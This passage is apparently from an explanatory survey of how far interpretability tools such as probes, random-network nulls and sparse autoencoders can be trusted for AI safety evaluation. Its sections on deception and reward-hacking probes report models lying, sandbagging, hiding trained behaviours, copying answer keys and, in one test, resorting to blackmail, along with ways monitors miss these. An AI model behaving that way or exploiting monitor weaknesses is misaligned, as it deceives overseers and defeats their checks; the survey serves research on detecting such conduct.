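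*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and some worse ones. It calls an explanation a "dead salmon" if a full analysis produces it for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In its demonstration, a BERT network with random weights processed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled as positive or negative. For every layer, the analysis averaged the activations over each sentence and found the directions along which these averages varied most. Some of those directions correlated with the label at the 5% significance level. A simple probe also predicted the labels of unseen sentences better than chance.

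The correlations result from the same error as the salmon study, and a standard correction should remove them. The probe's success, however, needn't be a fluke. A random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, so the average for a sentence retains some information about its words. With enough labelled sentences, a probe can learn to recognise praise from this information. The information is in the activations, but it came from the text, and the probe learned from the labels how to use it.

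The paper separates four ways for an interpretability result to fail. Here they are with the evaluation-awareness probe as the example:

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the running example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | Another 16 pairs of prompts would give a different direction | More data, repeated runs, correction for multiple tests |
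| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No single direction separates tests from real use | Measuring the remaining error, and permitting other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The direction could represent exam questions or a suspicion of being watched | New experiments on which the explanations disagree, or a justified restriction on which explanations to consider |
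| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The researchers measured one thing and claimed another | They measured whether a probe can tell prompts apart, and claimed that the model believes something | Suitable nulls, and a narrower claim |

Researchers know how to deal with estimation error, and good nulls catch many cases of mismatch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards non-identifiability as the deeper problem because better estimates of uncertainty don't resolve it.

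### Explanations as predictions about a network

To show when explanations are tied in this way, the paper treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that tries to answer questions about the network. A researcher has to specify three things: a distribution μ of questions, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how far a wrong answer is from the right one. Together these define an interpretability task. The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

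L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(q(C), Sₑ(q))

C is the network together with the inputs of interest, q(C) is the true answer to question q, and Sₑ(q) is the answer that the explanation gives. The best explanation has the lowest risk. If even that risk is high, the task is misspecified. If several explanations share the lowest risk but differ in ways the researcher has not declared irrelevant, the task is not identifiable.

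Suppose a model sometimes remarks that it is being tested, and we try to predict whether it will do so on a given prompt. A wrong prediction scores 1 and a right one scores 0. One explanation, H, is that the model makes the remark whenever the prompt has a benchmark header. The other, M, is that it does so whenever the prompt is a multiple-choice question.

Suppose half the prompts are multiple-choice questions with headers and half are ordinary chat, and the model makes the remark on all of the first half and none of the second. Then L(H) = L(M) = 0, so either explanation fits these prompts, and collecting more prompts of the same two kinds won't change that.

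Now suppose 20% of the prompts are multiple-choice questions without headers. If the model makes the remark on all of them, L(H) rises to 0.2 and L(M) stays at 0, so M is the better explanation. If it makes the remark on half of them, each explanation has a risk of 0.1. Neither is adequate, and the researcher needs to consider a third.

Probe accuracy fits this scheme. The questions are about the labels of recorded activations, the admissible explanations are linear classifiers, and D counts mistakes. The scheme adds the requirement that the researcher state these choices. If the researcher admitted only H in the example, H would win, but readers could see that its win was assumed. Dropping the prompts that H gets wrong wouldn't make it beat M either. When an explanation answers every question correctly, as M does in the first version of the larger test, removing questions can let others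 tie with it but not beat it.

The paper argues that identifiability matters even to researchers who believe a network runs one particular algorithm and want to find it rather than build a useful stand-in, because evidence that fits several algorithms isn't enough to tell which one the network runs. Choosing the simplest explanation that fits often helps, but two rival explanations can be equally simple. A more serious limitation is that the scheme doesn't tell a researcher which questions would separate the rivals. H and M were easy to separate because we knew to remove the header. The paper calls its framework tentative and exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

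### Measuring from the null instead of from chance

Nulls are easier to apply than the rest of the framework. In another invented example, a probe separates test prompts from real ones with 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then give 20 copies of the network different random weights and train a new probe on each in the same way. These probes average 70% accuracy, and the best reaches 75%.

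With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

No copy reached 78%, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy had reached 79%, p would have been 2/21, or about 0.095. The formula adds 1 because it counts the real network among the candidates. If training had made no difference, the real network would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest, so with 20 copies p can't be lower than 1/21, however good the probe is. With 100 copies, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

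Using untrained copies of the network as the baseline, instead of chance, changes the size of the effect more than its significance. The probe scores 28 percentage points above chance but only 8 above the average for the copies. A probe gets the other 20 points even on a network that has learned nothing, so they aren't evidence that the model recognises tests.

The copies must also go through the whole analysis. If the researchers tried 24 layers and reported the best one, they should also take the best of 24 layers from each copy. Otherwise they are comparing the real network's luckiest result with the copies' ordinary ones, and chance alone could produce a false finding, as it did with the salmon.

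*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three comparisons of this kind, each with 100 randomized networks. In the sentiment test, which used 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomized networks, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomized networks.

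The third comparison tested a claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The null kept the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model assigns to tokens before the first layer, and randomized everything after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, the figure was about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, although by the end of the network the difference was highly statistically significant, with a Z-score of about 25. So the later layers add to the map, but much of what the probe reads is already in the embeddings.

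### What each null rules out

The Pythia null could separate the layers' contribution from that of the embeddings because it changed only the layers. Other nulls answer other questions.

| Null | What stays the same | What a result above the null rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the prompts | The probe merely fitted noise | The probe relies on wording or topic |
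| All weights random | The architecture and the prompts | The text and the architecture are enough to produce the result | The trained embeddings are enough |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The architecture, the prompts and the embeddings | The embeddings are enough | Which layers matter, and whether the model uses the information |
| One block random | The rest of the network | The result would be as strong without that block's training | What the block does |
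| Activations randomly rotated | All the information at that layer | The result would look the same in arbitrary coordinates | Whether the special coordinates have the proposed meaning |
| Partly trained network | The architecture and the earlier part of training | Earlier training is enough | Which part of later training made the difference |

The right test depends on the claim. Rotation is a good test of a claim about a single neuron, because a neuron is one coordinate and rotation mixes the coordinates. If randomly rotated activations produce equally convincing "neurons", the original ones weren't special. Rotation is usually no test of a linear probe, because a probe trained on the rotated activations can rotate with them, like the direction v in the toy network, and do just as well.

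These checks don't have to take much compute. Shuffling labels or rotating recorded activations doesn't require retraining the model, and randomizing one block takes only another run through the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* nevertheless calls passing such a test "a low bar". A network with random weights lacks almost everything a trained network has, so beating it shows only that training added something the tool responds to. Explanations H and M could both beat a random null easily and still be tied with each other. The comparison also does not establish that the model uses what the probe found. The test is still worth running, because sparse autoencoders and causal methods have also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

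Failing the test doesn't prove that a layer lacks the information either. BERT's other layers may still contain information about nouns and verbs, despite the part-of-speech result. Much of that information is available from the words themselves and is preserved by random layers, so the null score is already high and leaves little room for improvement.

Probes for evaluation awareness have both problems. Benchmarks and chat are worded differently, so a probe can partly tell them apart even in a random network. A trained network also represents their topic, tone and genre, any of which could raise the probe's accuracy from 70% to 78%. The ideal null would be a model that understands the prompts equally well but doesn't recognise tests, which is much harder to obtain than a set of random weights. Researchers can partly make up for this by matching tests and real requests in topic, tone and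 format. If the probe then does no better than it does on the random copies, the extra 8 points probably came from the style of the prompts.

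## Does reading a concept from activations show that the model uses it?

Linear probes are the standard way to read a concept from a language model's activations. To train one for evaluation awareness, researchers run the model on prompts labelled "test" or "real use" and record a list of activations, a, for each prompt, usually from one layer and often averaged over the tokens. The probe has one weight per activation, which together form a list θ, and a constant b. It turns the activations into a score, and the score into a probability that the prompt is a test:

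s = θ · a + b, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the toy network's stream, (2, 4), came from a prompt labelled as a test. With θ = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −4, the score is 0.4 and the probability is 60%. The label means it should be 100%, so the training procedure adds a small multiple of the activations to θ and a small amount to b, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. With a step size of 0.1, θ becomes about (0.68, 0.96) and b becomes −3.96, which raises the probability to 78%. A prompt labelled as real use would move θ and b the other way.

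Researchers then score the probe on prompts left out of training, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise the labels of a few hundred prompts. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.5 for guessing. If three test prompts score 3, 2 and 0.5, and three real ones score 1, 0 and −1, the test prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

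Held-out prompts usually come from the same collection as the training prompts. If all the tests in that collection are multiple-choice questions, a probe that detects multiple-choice questions will get a perfect score on the held-out prompts too.

### What the words give away

A simple way to check for this is to train a second classifier on the text alone, without the activations. The usual one counts the words in each text, gives more weight to rare words, and learns which words predict the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of model-internal information only to the extent that it beats such baselines.

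An activation probe can be only slightly better than word counts at detecting a concept. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear. On responses from Gemma-3-12B, a classifier using only word counts reached AUROCs of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, and the activation probe scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher than word counts.

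The baseline also needs to use the same text as the model. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene. The probes beat a word-count baseline only modestly before the model had reasoned in writing, and substantially afterwards. The paper takes this as a sign that information about the decision develops during the reasoning. But the baseline used only the prompt, while the later activations also depend on what the model had written by then. A baseline that also used the written reasoning might have matched the probes.

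A network computes its activations from the text, so predicting a concept more accurately from activations than from word counts shows only that the network has extracted information that word counts don't capture. A better text-based method, such as another language model, might still find that information in the text.

### What the probe learned for itself

A probe can also learn the task from its labels, using activations that only identify the words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tag 17. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

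On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on random tags, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

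Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best solution to the control is a lookup table, because each word always has the same tag, whereas in real sentences a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. A high control score may partly reflect how easy it is to read word identity from the activations.

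A safety probe usually gives one label to a whole prompt or response, so memorising words is less of a concern than memorising some other recurring feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to such a case. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The researchers therefore gave the control probes labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, which position can't explain.

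Tests that corrupt the labels can be harder to interpret. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, predicted properties that people associate with words from BERT's embeddings. Replacing each word's category with a random one lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect, and they conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. But they left the other properties intact, so there was little reason to expect a large drop. Shuffling all the properties cut the score to 0.10.

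### When the label comes with a format

Probes for evaluation awareness are especially prone to this problem, because tests usually have a recognisable format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from chat messages of similar length. She then had another language model rewrite chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured problems, and the probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation. When the rewrite changed only the tone, to formal academic prose, the probe classified almost none of the messages as evaluation.

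Devbunova trained a second probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, and its error rate on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. She concludes that a probe can learn the purpose once format no longer predicts it. That is doubtful, because the probe may have learned only to tell the data sources apart. All the real-use messages, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chats, while the tests came from other collections. The probe also classified all the conversational "tests" as evaluation, although these were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which give a model little reason to suspect a test.

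Other studies of evaluation-awareness probes also only partly controlled for differences in format. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compared its probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. These baselines are much cruder than a classifier that reads the text. Heidari and colleagues matched their 16 training pairs in style, length and topic, but they tested the resulting direction on benchmarks and real chats, which differ in format.

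### Removing what the probe found

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by deleting the information. In the toy network, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the stream (2, 4) a score of 4.4. Subtracting 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.64, 0.48), which scores zero. The network still answers "yes", by 0.16 to −0.40, so its answer didn't depend on what the probe was reading.

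In a real network, a single deletion rarely removes all the information a probe can use. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. They then used the edited activations to generate BERT's word predictions. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

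| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT appears to use parts of speech, since deleting that information from its activations did far more damage than random deletion. Probes could also read where phrases start, but deleting that information did no harm. The evidence is weaker for grammatical relations, which Elazar and colleagues also count as important, because removing them took 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and deleting as many random directions did almost as much damage.

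The result for phrases applies only to that layer and that way of running BERT. The model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random deletion did. The method removes only what a linear probe can find.

### Deception probes

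*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the best-known deception probe, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers supply the same reply in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. Because the replies are identical, the probe has to learn from the system prompt's effect on the activations.

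The original team reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) traced the second figure to an apparent discrepancy in the code. The probe averages its scores over each response, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores. With the threshold set on whole responses, the detection rate on one data set fell from 96% to 73.2%. This error wouldn't affect the AUROCs, because they don't depend on a threshold.

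The probe also works much better on some data sets than on others. Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt it for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten data sets, where its AUROC averaged 0.689. It reached 0.984 on one, but 0.374, which is worse than guessing, on a set in which models lie about facts under pressure. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer explained 2.7%.

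Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied why transfer fails. Their probe, trained on role-play with Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging. A probe trained directly on the sandbagging data reached 0.869, so the activations contained something that separated honest from deceptive responses. When they restricted the role-play probe to about 14 directions, chosen using labelled sandbagging examples, it reached 0.832 on sandbagging. A developer facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have labelled examples of it to choose directions with.

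Successful transfer can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The paper acknowledges that the lies shared a template, which the probe may have learned instead of dishonesty.

Neither Natarajan and colleagues nor Yoo and Skapars compared their probes with a text-only reader. Cooney and colleagues told models to lie about facts the models knew, then compared a deception probe with a language model judge that read each response and any written reasoning before it. The judge beat the probe on every model except Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, none of which writes out its reasoning before answering. On Llama, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) was 0.53, against 0.84 for the probe. But the judge could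 not see the system prompt, while Llama had the instruction to lie in its context when it produced the activations. The probe's advantage may come partly from detecting that instruction.

They also trained models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. On these models, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52 and the judge scored 0.82. The probe had reached 0.85 on prompted lies. The comparison favours the judge, because they had kept only training examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The probe's AUROC was still 0.75, so it tended to score lies above honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated them.

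It is also unclear whether the training examples involve deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions, and that some prompts may change what a model believes instead of making it lie. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned to do so automatically, without aiming to mislead her. A probe trained on "Pretend you are a deceptive person" could therefore detect pretending rather than deception. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier tests in which such probes often flagged fiction and role-play.

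### Reward-hacking probes

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. They computed a direction from the difference between average activations on simple, synthetic code examples.

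To find out what the direction represents, they looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information for later. These examples suggest that the direction responds to the topic of cheating. The claim in the title that models "know" they are cheating would require evidence that the direction tracks a model's view of its own conduct. Goodfire's examples of hacking also include models recognising that they are being evaluated, so the probes may partly detect evaluation awareness.

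Goodfire compared its probes with language models that monitor the written reasoning, and reports that the probes catch hacks the monitors miss. Whether the probes are better overall also depends on how many hacks only the monitors catch, and on how many honest runs each method flags. For example, if 96% of runs contain a hack, a detector that flags every run catches every hack and is right 96% of the time, even though it can't distinguish hacks from honest runs.

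Language models that read the text can be strong competitors to probes. In *RH-Detect* (2026), the best language-model judge reached an AUROC of 0.962 for reward hacking without any special training. But the four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections containing long transcripts of tool use. Probes therefore have the most room to improve detection in long agent runs.

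### From a good reading to a good decision

Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, proposes four checks before anyone claims that an internal signal helps with safety:

1. Is the model's output already enough? Researchers should look at the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and not just at one answer.
2. Is the input already enough? A text baseline should get the same training labels as the probe.
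3. Does the signal remain when nobody asks the model for a verdict? A question such as "Is this code suspicious?" may create the signal that the probe then finds.
4. Does the signal work under the intended policy, with realistic rates of misconduct, limits on human review and costs of error?

One of Erramilli's probes failed the first check. It used Qwen2.5-7B's activations to classify whether a request, such as deleting a file, exceeded the user's permissions. It separated the two kinds of request perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but its average loss was 3.334 because its scores directed limited reviews to minor violations. Multiplying its score by the severity of the action lowered the AUROC to 0.954 but reduced the loss to 2.155. A text classifier weighted the same way did about as well (2.032), and the model's own output scores did better (1.744), close to the best possible loss of 1.740.

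On another task, finding programs with a hidden backdoor, the activations did add useful information. A probe on the same model reached an AUROC of 0.979 without the model being asked for a verdict, compared with 0.868 for a text classifier and 0.830 for a classifier trained on the model's output scores. With backdoors in 1% of programs and reviewers able to inspect 2% of programs, the probe missed 2.65 backdoors on average and the text classifier missed 9.05. The text classifier used only word and character features, so a classifier better at analysing code might narrow the gap.

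Erramilli also analyses what happens when researchers edit activations until a probe gives the desired reading. Let ê₀ be the target minus the probe's first reading. After T edits, the target minus the true value is

e = pᵀê₀ − m₀ − ρ(1 − pᵀ)ê₀

Here p is the fraction of the reported error that remains after each edit, m₀ is the true value minus the reading at the start, and ρ measures how differently the true value and the reading respond to an edit. If the true value moves half as far as the reading, ρ is −0.5.

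Suppose researchers want to reduce evaluation awareness to zero. The probe reads 1 and the true value is 1.2, so ê₀ is −1 and m₀ is 0.2. If each edit halves the reported error, the probe reads almost zero after ten edits. With ρ = −0.5, e is then about −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7, so the true value is still about 0.7. More edits won't help, because the reported error is already almost zero. Even with ρ = 0, the probe's initial error of 0.2 would remain.

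The equation is exact only for linear systems. In small transformers that Erramilli trained, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual final error. Using the equation requires an independent measurement of the true value, which researchers don't have for evaluation awareness.

### What a good score supports

A good probe score can support the first of the four claims about evaluation awareness, that the information is present. It justifies saying only that activations at this layer separate these tests from these real requests on new examples, better than the text baseline and an untrained network do. Calling the information "evaluation awareness" also requires tests and real requests that share a format, and labels that reflect how the model classified each prompt.

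The phrase-boundary example in BERT shows why a probe score isn't enough to support the second claim, that the model uses the information. To support that claim for evaluation awareness, researchers would have to delete the information and find that behaviour changes more than it does after random deletions. A probe score can only suggest where to look for a mechanism.

A low probe score is weak evidence that a concept is absent. Both of Devbunova's probes classified every prompt from HarmBench, the set of harmful requests, as ordinary use. A probe that did the same on another model would have missed the awareness that Donnelly and colleagues found in that model's written reasoning about those prompts.

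## Do the features found by sparse autoencoders belong to the model?

A probe can find only a concept that the researcher chose in advance. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers train on unlabelled activations to get a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, which they then try to name. An evaluator might hope to find a feature for "this is a test" without writing any test prompts. Training without labels avoids the problem of badly chosen ones, but SAEs rely on other assumptions, which come from a theory of how networks store concepts.

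### More concepts than numbers

According to this theory, superposition, a network can represent more concepts at a layer than it has numbers there. It gives each concept a direction and relies on few concepts being active at once. For example, two numbers can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. When only the first concept is present, the stream is (1, 0). Scoring it along the three directions, as a probe would, gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative scores to zero gives the correct reading. When the first two concepts are present, the stream is (0.5, 0.87), and each of those two scores only 0.5. When all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0), which is the same as when none is present.

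In this scheme, neither number stands for a single concept. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard example, cited by Anthropic (2023), is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is only one possible explanation for such units, as Chan (2024) points out in *Superposition Is Not "Just" Neuron Polysemanticity*. Two concepts with the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) fit into two numbers without superposition, but each number still depends on both concepts.

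### How an SAE builds its dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, with one strength for each feature:

z = ReLU(W x + b)

W and b are learned, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, in proportion to their strengths, plus a learned constant c:

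x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some designs limit the number of active features instead. One of them, TopK, keeps only the k strongest.

The sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, can create features that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network represents "French" along (1, 0) and "legal" along (0, 1), and French legal text produces the activation (3, 4). These two features rebuild it exactly, with a total strength of 3 + 4 = 7. A single "French legal" feature along (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds it exactly, with a strength of 5. If such text is common and the dictionary has a spare entry, training favours the combined feature, even if the network uses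 "French" and "legal" only separately.

The size of the dictionary therefore affects which concepts seem to be present. Each SAE feature is also a single direction, so if a model laid out the days of the week around a circle, an SAE would tend to split the circle into separate features, and a researcher reading the dictionary could miss it. A TopK design is also based on the assumption that every token involves the same number of concepts.

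The features come without names, so a language model usually writes a description of each one after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Researchers can score the description by fuzzing. They mark the tokens that activate the feature in some passages and other tokens in the rest, and a language model uses the description to judge which passages are marked correctly. Its performance is reported as an AUROC, as for a probe.

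### A test with a known dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs find the right dictionary when there is one. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time, so the activations fit the theory of superposition exactly. They also gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

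When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs produced reconstructions that explained about 67% of the variation in the activations, but they recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on active features, which leaves fewer alternative ways to rebuild the data.

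Real concepts differ greatly in how often they occur. In a second version, the most common directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Researchers often train SAEs on ordinary web text, where few passages are likely to involve an AI being tested. The absence of a dictionary entry for the concept of an AI being tested is therefore little evidence that the model lacks it.

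The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can affect the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a leading SAE's reconstruction typically makes the predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer SAE designs may do better.

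### Random networks and random dictionaries

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers compare SAEs with nulls instead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

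In the largest model, the scores for feature descriptions overlapped between the trained and random networks, while the control scored close to chance. Random layers preserve much of the structure of their input, so even in a network that has learned nothing, an SAE can find a feature that responds to the word "the". The description of that feature is accurate, but it describes a property of the text. Similarly, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews from an untrained BERT. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score for the descriptions can't show that SAEs have found what a trained network learned, not that SAEs miss it.

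Korznikov and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and kept part of each SAE random. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting value was at least 0.8 (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined which text activated each feature. These partly random SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

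| Measure | What it tests | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How much of the variation in activations the SAE rebuilds | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions | Whether a feature's description predicts when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | Whether individual features match known concepts, such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | Whether changing features alters the model in a precise, targeted way | 0.72 | 0.73 |

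All three versions of the SAE could still learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space with Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a direction limited in this way can still learn a lot. In the other two versions, the part of the SAE that wasn't frozen could still learn. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that fully trained dictionaries are arbitrary, but much stronger evidence that these four measures can't be used to determine whether a dictionary is the right one.

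Korznikov and colleagues tried the second version because they had noticed that an SAE's error levels off while its directions are still close to their random starting values. If that is typical, SAEs with different starting values should end up with different dictionaries. Biderman and colleagues cite a study by Paulo and Belrose that found this can happen. SAEs can therefore fail Regnault's test for thermometers, which was whether instruments of the same type agree.

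Two SAEs could find different features that are all real, if the model has many more concepts than a dictionary has entries. A feature that appears in many runs is more credible than one that appears once, but agreement between runs can't rule out artefacts that all the runs share. The "French legal" feature, for example, might appear in every run because they all use the same penalty.

### What the features have in their favour

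Some measures do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite one study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess than in random ones, and another in which description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. They also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained networks the spread increased from layer to layer, while in random ones most features responded to only one or a few tokens. So an evaluator who finds a feature labelled "being tested" should check whether it responds to anything besides the word "test".

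Some features also change a model's behaviour in the way their descriptions predict. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two features from a close relative of the SAE, both apparently about the colour green. Both were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature's connections to later features suggested that it was about the numerical colour codes used in web pages. The researchers therefore asked for the code for green, a test this interpretation could easily have failed, and suppressing the feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

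However, that prediction came from the feature's connections, whereas most descriptions are based on the passages that activate a feature. Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect, with 0 being a perfect score and 0.5 the average for guessing. With only the activating passages, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the connections and the words that each feature promotes improved the score to 0.355. The researchers had chosen these groups to be difficult, but safety evaluators may face similar ones. In another example, several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail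 in a test when amplified.

Successful steering also doesn't prove that a dictionary is the right one, since the partly random SAEs did just as well at causal editing. For many purposes, though, a dictionary can be useful without being the only right one, just as a city can be usefully divided into postcodes or school districts. An evaluator who uses a feature to flag suspicious transcripts mainly needs to know how often those flags are wrong. Researchers can also use a feature as a lead for further experiments, or compare it with an activation verbalizer's description.

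Whether an SAE's features are unique matters more for claims about which concepts the model itself distinguishes. Donnelly and colleagues found that recognising an exam question is different from suspecting that someone is checking how you behave. The model may treat these separately even if an SAE has a single feature for both. If the SAE has two features, the split may result from using a larger dictionary or a different sparsity penalty.

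### Are single neurons readable after all?

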